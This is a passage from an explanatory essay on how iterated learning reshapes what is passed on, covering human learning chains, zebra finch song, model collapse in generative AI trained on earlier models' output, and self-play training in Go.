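This happens because each speaker's language influences later learners only through what the next learner hears, while every learner applies the prior again. If 80% of speakers already use A, the learner's prior matches the actual share, and correctly updating it on what the learner hears leaves the average at 80%. If the share is anything else, each generation moves it closer to 80%. In a chain that starts with B, the chance of A is 37% after one learner, 57% after two, 77% after five and almost 80% after ten.

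Better data only delays this. The gap between the current share and 80% halves in about one generation when sentences fit the speaker's language 90% of the time, and in about eleven when they fit 99% of the time. A learner with a prior can reinvent language B even if nobody has spoken it for generations, whereas the makers in the copying model can't bring back a lost work.

The theorem holds whether or not the prior is good. If A and B are rival claims about the world and B is true, learners in a chain that starts with B will eventually be wrong 80% of the time, even though each one reasons correctly from what they heard.

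The way learners choose also matters. If they always pick the more probable language instead of choosing at random, the learners in the example follow whatever sentence they hear, and A and B each end up with half the speakers. But if the prior for A is above 0.9, a single sentence that fits B can't outweigh it, and everyone ends up with A. A chain can therefore hide a fairly strong leaning or make a slightly stronger one universal. Kirby describes a model of this kind in which weak and strong preferences for regular grammar led to equally regular languages, but languages became more regular when each learner heard less data. One can't judge the strength of people's leanings from their culture alone.

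The proof also assumes that each learner hears only one earlier learner and that events in the world don't influence what people say beyond what the learners already expect. But experiments show that the world can influence a language. In one that Carr and colleagues mention, similar people labeled squares of different shades and sizes and arrived at different languages because they saw different squares. The labels came to mark shade in chains where the squares fell into light and dark groups, and size in chains where they fell into large and small groups.

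Griffiths and Kalish, with another psychologist, tested the prediction on 288 students. Each student saw horizontal bars of various widths and learned the height of the vertical bar that went with each one. The student's answers on a later test became the lesson for the next student in a chain of nine. Earlier research had found that people tend to expect a simple rule, that wider means taller. Eight chains started from each of four patterns: wider means taller, wider means shorter, a U-shaped curve, or random pairings. Of the 32 chains, 28 settled on "wider means taller", usually within a few generations. Three settled on "wider means shorter", only two of which had started there. One didn't settle, and none settled on the U-shaped curve. The same process that turned random pairings into a clear rule also replaced correct rules with a wrong one in other chains.

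Chains sometimes keep what they started with. Kirby and colleagues cite experiments in which chimpanzees and children learned one of two ways to open a puzzle box by watching the previous animal or child. In chains of up to ten learners, the last still used the technique that the experimenters had shown the first. Both techniques opened the box and were easy to copy, so learners had little reason to switch. Similarly, in the example with very accurate sentences, the starting language can last for a long time.

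### Songs from isolated finches

Young male zebra finches learn to sing by imitating an adult male. A male that grows up without hearing one develops an odd song, with drawn-out or stuttered notes and an irregular rhythm. In 2009, Fehér, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when these isolated birds are the only teachers (*De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*). They put 13 young males one at a time in a soundproof box with an unrelated isolate. Some of these pupils then taught other young birds, in lines that ran for up to five generations.

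The pupils imitated the isolates' notes but changed them in consistent ways. They copied notes shorter than about 230 milliseconds accurately and shortened longer ones. One pupil cut a note of 367 milliseconds to 243. If a single note dominated the tutor's song, the pupil sang it less often. Of the 13 pupils, 12 moved closer to normal finch song than their tutors on at least one of three timescales, whereas careless copying alone would have scattered their songs in all directions around their tutors'. On a combined measure of the sound's fine detail, isolates averaged 1.3, their pupils 0.3 and later generations 0.03, compared with −0.4 for normal birds. Within three or four generations, the songs resembled normal ones, although the later birds still differed in how long they held a sound.

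The researchers founded a small colony with one isolated male and three females. Over two years, the descendants' songs also moved toward normal, and their rhythm changed even more than it had in the boxes. This is weaker evidence than the one-to-one lessons because there was only one colony.

A closed loop can therefore improve a medium if the learners' leanings are good. The finches received no songs from outside the experiment, but their leanings are probably partly genetic, in which case they come from a long history of natural selection. The improvement also depended on a poor starting point. If the founders had sung something unusually elaborate that finches find hard to learn, the same leanings might have made the song plainer.

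Fehér and colleagues measured how closely the finches' songs resembled normal song, which is a kind of accuracy. They did not determine whether female finches prefer the later songs, which would be a better test of quality.

Normal songs differ from one another, and finches also seem to have a tendency that keeps them varied. *Balanced imitation sustains song culture in zebra finches* (Tchernichovski, Eisenberg-Edidin and Jarvis, 2021) compared 160 pairs of tutors and pupils from a large colony. Some families copied accurately for generations and others poorly. Genes did not explain the difference, because foster pupils copied their tutors about as well or as badly as biological sons did. Pupils improvised more when their tutor's song had little variety. The random copying model includes no such response to a loss of variety.

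## AI models trained only on earlier models' output

The zebra finches improved on their tutors' songs because they happened to lean toward normal song. AI models also have leanings, but not necessarily toward the data people want them to reproduce.

A generative model is a program that produces new items resembling its training data. It assigns probabilities to possible items, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the training items more probable. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise that a computer has added to pictures. They make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Producing items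 in these ways is called sampling. The process becomes a loop when someone trains the next model only on these samples, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) likens to learning too much from one's own voice.

Shumailov and colleagues trace the resulting damage to three kinds of error. The first is sampling error: a finite sample leaves out some of what the model could have produced, so the next model's training data lacks it. This is the loss in the copying model, and it would disappear if samples were infinitely large. The second is limited expressiveness. If the data form two separate clusters and a model can represent only a single cluster, it will place much of its output in the gap between the two, however much data it is trained on. The third is imperfect learning, in which the training procedure misses the best fit even though the model could represent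 it.

These errors sometimes cancel out, but more often they add up. In what Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse, the model loses the rare items in the tail of the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. Average performance can hide early collapse because rare items hardly affect an average.

### What sampling error does by itself

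As in the copying model, a rare item can drop out by chance in a single round. An item that makes up 0.1% of the data has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of being missing from a sample of 1,000. If the new model gives no probability to items it hasn't seen, the missing item never returns in a closed loop.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how long a word survives when each model is trained only on the previous model's output. By its formula, a word that occurs once in the original text has about a 2% chance of lasting 100 rounds. The chance is about 18% for a word that occurs ten times and about 86% for one that occurs 100 times.

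A language model also has to learn which words follow which. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simple model that learns the next token separately for each context, meaning the few tokens before it. If a context occurs n times in each round's training data, the tokens that follow it behave like n works in the copying model, and each token's chance of being the last one left equals its original share. Even in a very large body of text, n is small for most contexts. A loop could therefore keep the many ways people continue "I think that" for a long time, while an unusual phrase soon has only one continuation left.

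The second example concerns a measurement, such as height. Suppose the original data follow a normal curve, which a model describes by its mean and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The model produces 100 values, the next model fits its own curve to them, and so on. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the 100 values most probable. It measures their distances from their own mean, which fits them better than the true mean does, so it underestimates the variance. On average it finds (n − 1)/n of the true figure, a familiar bias that also appears in the first round of the loop studied by Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, and 100 rounds keep

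(1 − 1/100)^100 ≈ 0.37.

This is again the rule from the copying model, with variance in place of H.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias. The average variance over many runs then stays constant, but the variance in almost every run still shrinks toward zero. For example, if each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chances, the average multiplier is 1, but a rise followed by a fall leaves only 0.75 of the original. Over many rounds, the variance shrinks in nearly all runs but grows enough in a few to keep the average constant. For the normal curve with 100 samples and the unbiased estimate, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds and less than 0.01% after 1,000.

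Removing the bias still helps. With maximum likelihood, a typical run keeps only about 13% after 100 rounds, compared with an average of 37%. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that biased estimates speed up the loss of diversity and that correcting them slows it. But *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run is what matters in practice, because developers can't afford to train thousands of series of large models and average the results.

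The same distinction applies to a theorem by Shumailov and colleagues, which states that the variance goes to zero and the expected distance between the later curves and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this distance grows because the mean moves a little at random in each round, not because the tails are lost. The expected distance is also an average over runs. In a single run, according to Suresh and colleagues, the mean eventually settles, since samples from a curve with almost no spread can hardly move it.

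### The language model experiment

To test the effect on a neural network, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters that Meta released in 2022. They first fine-tuned it (continued its training) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and the fine-tuned model generated the next 64 tokens after each block. The researchers fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which formed a new training set of the same size. They repeated this up to a ninth generation and ran the series five times.

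The researchers scored each model by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text kept out of training. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When the researchers kept no original data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. But the models in this version were trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

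Before fine-tuning, OPT-125M had a perplexity of 115, so the later models still learned much of the task from model-generated text. Their writing looks worse than the scores suggest. Given a prompt about how medieval builders designed church towers, the first model already contradicted itself by dating an eighteenth-century church to the late nineteenth century. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers penalized repetition, perplexity doubled compared with the original.

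Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also more that it would almost never have produced. Random copying can't create anything new, so it explains only the loss of rare items. The strange text must come from errors in learning, which later models then learned as if they were part of the language.

The loop wasn't fully closed, because the prompts in every generation came from real articles. But the researchers generated the text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This removes more of the unlikely text in each round than sampling error alone would, so the result doesn't show how quickly a loop that used random sampling would decline.

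The experiment was also small for 2024. The wikitext2 collection has about two million tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3, released the same year, on 15 trillion. Shumailov and colleagues chose fine-tuning because training larger models from scratch would have used so much energy. They showed that the mechanism can operate in a language model, but the rise from 20 to 28 can't be used to estimate how much a current model would lose.

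An earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), measured accuracy and diversity separately. Over the generations, its models' output became more correct but less varied, so a test that counted only correct answers would have shown an improvement. By the fiftieth generation, some versions of the training loop had lost all their diversity.

### Faces and handwritten digits

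Alemohammad and colleagues trained a new image generator from scratch in each generation, which makes their loop a cleaner test. They trained the first, a StyleGAN2 model, on 70,000 photographs of faces, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. They trained each later generator only on 70,000 pictures made by the one before it. Faint cross-hatching in the early pictures grew stronger with each generation, until it was obvious on the faces.

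The researchers measured quality by precision, the share of generated pictures that closely resemble real ones. They measured diversity by recall, the share of real pictures that closely resemble generated ones. Both fell over five generations. The researchers also trained a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits, and by the tenth generation its digits were illegible.

People who publish AI pictures, though, usually pick the best-looking ones rather than a random sample, or use a setting that has a similar effect by keeping the output close to the model's most typical images. When Alemohammad and colleagues used such a setting, the digits stayed legible, but the model drew each digit nearly the same way every time, and recall fell to about zero. With faces, precision improved, but recall fell faster than it had without the setting.

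The normal curve shows why quality and diversity trade off. Suppose each model samples from a curve with only 80% of the variance it has estimated. After ten rounds, 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the variance is left on average, even with unbiased estimates and an enormous sample. Sampling error alone, with 100 values per round, would typically remove only about a tenth of the variance in ten rounds. As the curve narrows, its mean also stops drifting, so the output stays close to the center of the original data, which corresponds to pictures that remain realistic because they have become so alike.

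*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) reports a similar effect in Stable Diffusion, a larger model that makes pictures from text descriptions. Guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the picture follows the description, affected the speed of collapse more than any other factor tested. Reducing guidance slowed the damage up to a point, but very low settings made it worse again.

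The number of steps used to remove noise also matters more in a loop than in a single model, because a flaw that is negligible in one generation can become important after ten. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) found that 50 steps were enough to get the best pictures from one model, but by the tenth generation, adding more steps kept improving the result.

### Diffusion models in 2026

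One such flaw is that a diffusion model normally stops removing noise slightly before the end, because the calculation becomes unstable in the last steps. This leaves a trace of noise in the picture. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) proved in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* that this alone makes a loop drift away from the original data, even if every model learns perfectly.

The paper also derives the long-run result when a share α of each round's training data is fresh and the rest comes from the previous model. A share α of the output has picked up the trace of noise once, a share α(1 − α) twice, α(1 − α)² three times, and so on. The average is 1/α times, which is twice if half the data are fresh and 100 times if 1% are. Fine detail disappears first, while broad features such as the data's average last longer. In the ideal case, developers can stop the noise from building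 up by moving the stopping point steadily closer to the end with each generation.

As α approaches zero, the output approaches pure noise, whatever the original pictures showed. This resembles the chains of human learners, whose languages came to reflect the learners' leanings instead of the original language. "Collapse" can therefore mean opposite things. The digits selected for their looks shrank to a few nearly identical drawings, while accumulated noise spreads the output out until no picture is recognizable.

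Real models also make mistakes in learning. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), by the same three researchers, calculates how quickly fresh data reduce the effect of these mistakes. As long as the mistakes are small, one made m rounds ago has (1 − α)^(2m) times the weight of a new one, where α is the fraction of fresh data. With 10% fresh data, a mistake from ten rounds ago still has about 12% of its original weight, and with 50% it has about a millionth. Without fresh data, old mistakes keep their full weight. In a test on artificial data over 20 generations, clusters of points gradually dispersed when 10% of the data were fresh but remained stable at 90%.

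Recursive training can also damage a category without making it rarer. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained models on small pictures of clothing and accessories. Each round mixed real pictures with the previous model's output, and the researchers added noise to some of that output. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had made typical bags less typical and turned pictures of other items into something the classifier mistook for bags. Counting bags would have missed this problem, whatever its size. The researchers used very small training sets, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models.

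Another possible outcome is memorization. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that diffusion models shifted from creating new pictures toward reproducing the ones they had trained on as the training pictures became less varied over the generations. Choosing more varied training data reduced this effect. The study didn't establish why variety fell, but the possible causes it lists include sampling errors and the models' own biases.

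### Who would delete all the old data?

In most of the theory above and in the clearest experiments, each generation's training data completely replace the previous generation's. Schaeffer and colleagues object that no leading developer works this way. Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Developers who collect more data have little reason to delete what they already have. Among researchers who study full replacement, Seddik and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice, and Alemohammad and colleagues call it a worst case.

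Some of the alarm also depends on the word "collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. One counts any loss compared with training on real data, while another requires the error to keep growing without limit. The OPT-125M experiment meets the first definition but apparently not the second. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the paper on that experiment, perplexity rose, fell back somewhat and then leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Readers who hear that language models "collapse" probably wouldn't expect perplexity to level off.

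Even under full replacement, sampling error takes a long time to remove common items. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that occurs 1,000 times in the original text has an even chance of lasting about 2,900 generations. If a company replaced its model every six months, that would take more than 1,400 years. Rare items are much more vulnerable, and Schaeffer and colleagues regard their loss as a real threat. Biased sampling can also do serious damage within a few generations, as the face and digit experiments showed.

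Turgeman and Tirer observe that generative models have kept improving dramatically, although the web now contains much of their predecessors' output. Developers have also used more computing power and better methods, so this doesn't prove that synthetic data are harmless. But it is hard to reconcile with a forecast of decline that assumes synthetic data fully replace human data. That forecast would apply only if developers deleted their archives, stopped collecting human writing and trained each new model only on the last one's output.

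## AI training that keeps human data

Developers can add a model's output to their human data without deleting anything. Researchers call this accumulation, as opposed to replacement, in which the output takes the place of the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. In its version of accumulation, every model adds a batch as large as the original data set, and nobody adds new human data. The original makes up half of the second model's training data, a tenth of the tenth model's and 1% of the hundredth's. Even so, in the case that the researchers could solve exactly, the hundredth model's expected error is only about 63% higher than the first model's. With replacement, it would be 100 times the first model's.

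### Why the error stops growing

Linear regression is the case that can be worked out exactly. It predicts a number, such as a house's price, as a weighted sum of other numbers, such as the house's size and age. The first model learns the weights from real prices. It then generates new prices for the same houses, with random noise added, and the next model learns from those.

Estimating an average shows how errors build up when each generation of data replaces the last. Suppose someone estimates a population's average height from 100 people, with an error of e₁. A model built on that estimate generates 100 new heights, whose average differs from the model's by e₂ through chance. The second estimate uses only these new heights, so it is off by e₁ + e₂, and the third is off by e₁ + e₂ + e₃. If these errors are independent and typically the same size, the expected squared error of the nth estimate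 is n times that of the first.

Under accumulation, the second estimate averages both batches. One batch is off by e₁ and the other by e₁ + e₂, so the result is off by e₁ + e₂/2. The third batch is a third of the data, so it adds only e₃/3. Squaring turns 1/2 and 1/3 into 1/4 and 1/9, and after n generations the expected squared error is the first one multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n².

The sum is 1.25 after two generations, 1.55 after ten and 1.63 after a hundred. It always stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, but it also never falls, so the synthetic data leaves the model somewhat worse than the first one.

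A developer who accumulates data also trains on more of it each time, which could explain the benefit by itself. To separate the two effects, suppose each model produces a batch as large as the whole accumulated pool would have been, and the developer throws everything else away. Each generation's contribution to the error then shrinks as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of these contributions has no upper limit, although it reaches only 2.9 after ten generations and 5.2 after a hundred. So a larger volume of data slows the growth of the error, but keeping the old data stops it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues credit this observation to Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe, who later wrote the main paper on the other side of the dispute.

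Dey and Donoho (2024) showed in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* that the same limit applies to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. With enough data, the estimates in these models behave almost like averages, so the errors add up in the same way. The proof holds the number of generations fixed while the data set grows, so it doesn't cover a modest data set that goes through thousands of generations.

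### Stories, molecules and faces

A theorem about regression may not hold for neural networks, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested the loop on three kinds of generative model. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch. When each new collection replaced the earlier data, the models got steadily worse at predicting stories like the originals, and by the eighth generation one was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the earlier data, later models predicted the originals' kind of story as well as the first model did or better. These models also had more training, but models trained on equally large, entirely synthetic collections still got worse,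 though more slowly than with replacement. The paper prints samples from the accumulation runs only up to the fifth generation, when the original stories still made up a fifth of the data.

When synthetic data replaced the earlier training data for a diffusion model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, most of the damage came in the first generation trained on synthetic data. When synthetic data was added to the earlier data instead, the error stayed roughly level over eight generations.

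The experiment with pictures of faces gives the weakest support for accumulation. The researchers used variational autoencoders, which learn to compress a picture into a few numbers and rebuild it. With replacement, the models eventually drew practically the same face every time. With accumulation, the error rose much more slowly but kept rising. The later models still drew both men and women but no longer seemed to produce rarer details such as glasses, even though the original photographs stayed in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, with a different kind of model and much less data, in which performance fell quickly even with accumulation.

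### A cost that more data can't remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, also using linear regression. They asked what happens when a developer trains once on a mixture with a fixed share of synthetic data and makes the whole mixture larger and larger. When the data far outnumber the weights, the expected error is approximately

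σ²d/n + p²c².

Here d is the number of weights to learn, n the number of examples, σ² the amount of random noise in them, and p the synthetic share. c² measures how far the relationship in the synthetic data departs from the true one. More data shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, so the error can't fall below p²c². That limit reaches zero only if the synthetic data is perfect or its share goes to zero.

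This is the basis of the paper's warning that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. The size of the effect depends on the synthetic share and the number of examples. For a model with 100 weights, and with σ² and c² both equal to 1, 1% synthetic data puts the floor at 0.0001. The ordinary error is larger than that until the developer has a million examples. Someone with 10,000 examples wouldn't notice the difference, but someone with 100 million would have about 100 times the error that purely real data would give. At a synthetic share of 10%, the floor is 100 times higher and equals the ordinary error at 10,000 examples.

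Dohmatob and colleagues also trained language models on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that normally comes with more data. The models did not clearly stop improving, although the researchers expected them to eventually. Using larger models did not reliably help. When the researchers trained only on synthetic stories, deeper networks did better than shallower ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion, probably because they learned the flaws of the synthetic text more thoroughly.

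### Two standards of comparison

Both theorems can be true because c² means something different in each loop. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' loop, the synthetic data is wrong only because the first model learned from a limited sample, so a larger original sample would have made that model's output more accurate. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the flaw in the synthetic data stays the same however much data there is. This suits a generator with a lasting bias, such as one that always writes in the same polished style.

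The two papers also compare the model with different baselines. After 100 generations of accumulation, the error is 1.63 times that of the first model. If all 100 batches had been real, the error would have fallen to a hundredth of the first model's, so the accumulating model's error is about 160 times larger than it would have been with only real data. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, define collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. By that definition the hundredth model has collapsed, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues say it has avoided collapse because its error has a limit.

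Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern the average error on real data, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or rise without limit. Four concern the model's output: its variety shrinks towards nothing, separate groups blur or vanish, rare items vanish, or items appear that the real data would never contain. The eighth, which Dohmatob and colleagues studied, is a change in how much a model improves with more data.

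Researchers who define collapse differently can read the same graph in opposite ways. In one of their face experiments, Alemohammad and colleagues kept the real photographs and added synthetic ones, and the error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that accumulation prevents it. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both the accumulation paper and the survey of definitions, though anyone can check the survey against the papers it classifies.

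The accumulation theorem also requires growing computing power, because the hundredth model trains on 100 times as much data as the first. A developer with a fixed computing budget would have to train on a sample of the pool, and the original data would make up a shrinking share of that sample. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error seemed to level off in such experiments, though nobody had proved that it must. They expect average performance to hold up as long as real data stays in the pool, but they also warn about losing rare items, which is consistent with the missing glasses.

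### When accumulation fails

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that when data accumulates, a model fitted by maximum likelihood stays close to the truth over any number of generations if each batch is large enough. This holds even as the share of real data goes to zero. The required batch size grows slowly, roughly as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations. The main condition is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the model's parameters changes its output only slightly.

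Without smoothness, accumulation can fail almost at once, even though all the original data stays in the training set. In one of Barzilai and Shamir's examples, the real values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the model can also put a little probability between 2 and 3. It does so after one round, because a finite sample never quite reaches 1. The next batch then has a fair chance of containing a value between 2 and 3. If it does, the best-fitting model puts a tall, narrow spike of probability on that value and ends up far from the truth. Barzilai and Shamir call such examples artificial and think that neural networks mostly satisfy the paper's conditions, at least approximately, but the examples show that keeping the original data is not always enough.

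A developer can also lose information before training starts. Researchers who work with thousands of measurements often use software to select the promising ones first. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, tested this step on 71 samples, each with 4,088 gene-activity measurements. When earlier models supplied the values to be predicted, the software selected different genes than it did with the real values, and a model using those genes did worse even when retrained on the real values. Accumulation helps only if the relevant measurements still rank above the irrelevant ones in the pooled data. If the order has reversed, adding data makes the wrong choice more certain.

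Models also learn from one another. Wu and colleagues draw a network with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. Some sources are stable, such as natural data or a model that no longer changes. By their definition, a model with no path from any stable source collapses, and so does any model that learns from it. In one of their examples, a model with one stable source collapses because it also learns from a model that trains only on its own output.

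### How much new human data is enough?

In the cases described so far, all the human data comes at the start. On the web, people keep adding new writing, but developers can't reliably tell it apart from AI text. Turgeman and Tirer studied this case for data that follow a normal curve. Each new batch mixes unlabeled real and synthetic items, and every model trains on the whole pool.

They found that whether the model approaches the true curve depends on the number of new real items in each round divided by the number of all items collected so far. If the sum of these fractions over the rounds grows without limit, the error goes to zero. If the sum levels off, the error stays bounded but never disappears. Equal batches with a constant 1% of real data are enough to bring the error to zero. A constant number of real items is not enough if the pool doubles each round, because the fractions then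 halve each time and their sum stays finite.

The condition concerns the very long run, but in practice how fast the error shrinks matters more. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, doubling the amount of data roughly halves the squared error of the estimated mean, as with purely real data. When 90% is synthetic, halving that error takes 32 times as much data. At 99% it takes about 10^15 times as much, so a guarantee that the model will eventually be right has no practical use.

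When 90 to 95% of a pool of a million items is synthetic, a model trained on the whole pool is only about as accurate as one trained on a thousandth of its real items alone. A developer who could identify the synthetic items would get a much more accurate model by removing them.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model on small photographs. Later models produced better pictures than the first when every batch included some real ones, but progress stopped after a while if the synthetic share was large, which the theory doesn't predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training method and small model may be responsible. Models trained without any real pictures in the batches never improved, but the damage stayed limited.

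Caswell's *The internet is full of AI slop* (June 2026) reports that "even tiny amounts of real human data" may keep AI from degrading. This is based on *Lost in Retraining* (2025), which studies the same broad family of statistical models as Dey and Donoho. It finds that a single outside data point may be enough to prevent collapse, and that a suitable prior can do the same.

A model can avoid collapse in this sense and still be inaccurate. Suppose each model is trained on one new real height and 99 heights generated by the previous model, with all other data discarded. The variance then settles, on average, at about two thirds of its true value, as diversity did in the copying model with one new work per generation. But the model's average height keeps drifting. If real heights typically vary by 7 centimeters around their average, the model's average is typically off by about 4 centimeters,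 compared with 0.7 for a model trained on 100 real heights.

Other researchers do give a minimum share of human data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that a loop settles into a stable region if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold, and Xie and Hu describe a task-dependent upper limit on the safe share of synthetic data. These results need not conflict with the finding that any constant share works in the long run, because they concern other kinds of loop and because a threshold that guarantees stability may be higher than necessary. Schaeffer and colleagues make the latter point about an earlier theorem, which people had taken as proof that collapse is inevitable below its threshold.

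In September, Parker (2026) reported in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* that a training method from *ForTIFAI* (2025) lets models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapse. A language model normally learns from every token during training. With this method, it skips tokens that it already predicts with high confidence, for instance above 90%, so training doesn't keep reinforcing what the model already favors. In a test over six generations, models trained this way scored higher than ordinary ones, but all of them got worse. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) found that a related method, which gives confident predictions less weight instead of skipping them, left the model too unsure of its answers, though adjusting a single setting afterwards largely corrected this. Methods like these delay the decline but don't supply any of the missing information.

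### What counts as real data

In these theorems, real data is a sample from the target distribution, the kind of data the model is meant to reproduce and is tested on. It need not come from people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the "real" stories in the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, and another language model, Mixtral, generated the original stories that Dohmatob and colleagues used. This doesn't invalidate either experiment, because the target was stories of that kind and the researchers had a genuine sample of them.

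Human writing can count as synthetic data under the definition used by Dohmatob and colleagues, which includes any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. Letters from 1850, for example, would count as synthetic for a model that has to write like today's newspapers.

The theorems therefore don't support Leonardo's advice to look at nature, or Miyazaki's to watch real people. If the target is human film criticism, a review by someone who has read only other reviews counts as real data like any other. Fresh samples keep a model faithful to its target, including the target's mistakes. A model that perfectly reproduced the literature on inclusion body myositis would repeat its poorly supported claim about beta-amyloid, and adding more papers of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

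## Self-training with an outside check

A program can overcome the mistakes in its training data if something outside it tests what it produces. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from nothing but the rules and millions of games against itself. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had started from human games and beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100 games to 0.

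The program's neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who is likely to win. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to explore about 1,600 continuations, which usually leads to a better move than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program then trains the network to predict both the winner and the moves the search chose. This improves the network's first guesses, which in turn improves the next search.

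AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games, with new games replacing old ones so that it used just the latest 500,000. The same kind of replacement made handwritten digits illegible within ten generations. The difference is that each game of Go has a winner, so resembling its predecessor wasn't enough for the program to win.

This check applies only to games that are played. By 2023, researchers had trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a strong open-source program that also learned by self-play, and the opponent won more than 97% of their games. An amateur then learned the opponent's main trick, surrounding a ring-shaped group of the program's stones, and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games. Such positions had presumably come up too rarely in KataGo's own games for it to learn that it was losing them.

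### Human players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players had always had the same check, yet the measured quality of their moves changed little between 1950 and 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the best move it could find. The move's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. Scores rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and superhuman programs became available in 2017.

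The flat stretch before 2016 may be partly a product of the method. Shin and colleagues gave each player a personal baseline, so they would have missed much of any gradual improvement from one generation of players to the next. The later rise is more convincing because it means people who were already professionals improved.

The researchers also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in earlier recorded games. This move tends to come later as records grow, but after 2016 and 2017 it began to come earlier. Before then, the first new move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterward, the gap was about 0.09 points.

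Players probably memorized some of the programs' moves, but memorization can't explain the whole change. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, and the other 60% improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though almost every game had reached a position with no precedent in the records by move 21. The rise in novelty also remained when Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between programs, dated as if they came before AlphaGo.

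The study doesn't establish that novelty caused the better play. KataGo may also give higher ratings to a style that players picked up from similar programs. Still, the timing suggests that the programs gave human Go some fresh input. These moves would have worked under the rules decades earlier if anyone had tried them and followed them up.

### Keeping the answers that pass

Developers use a related method to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a test discards the failures, and the model trains on the rest before trying again. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, 50 independent attempts include at least one correct solution with probability

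1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

Training on that solution makes the model more likely to succeed in the next round. The test is a verifier, meaning it applies a standard the model doesn't control.

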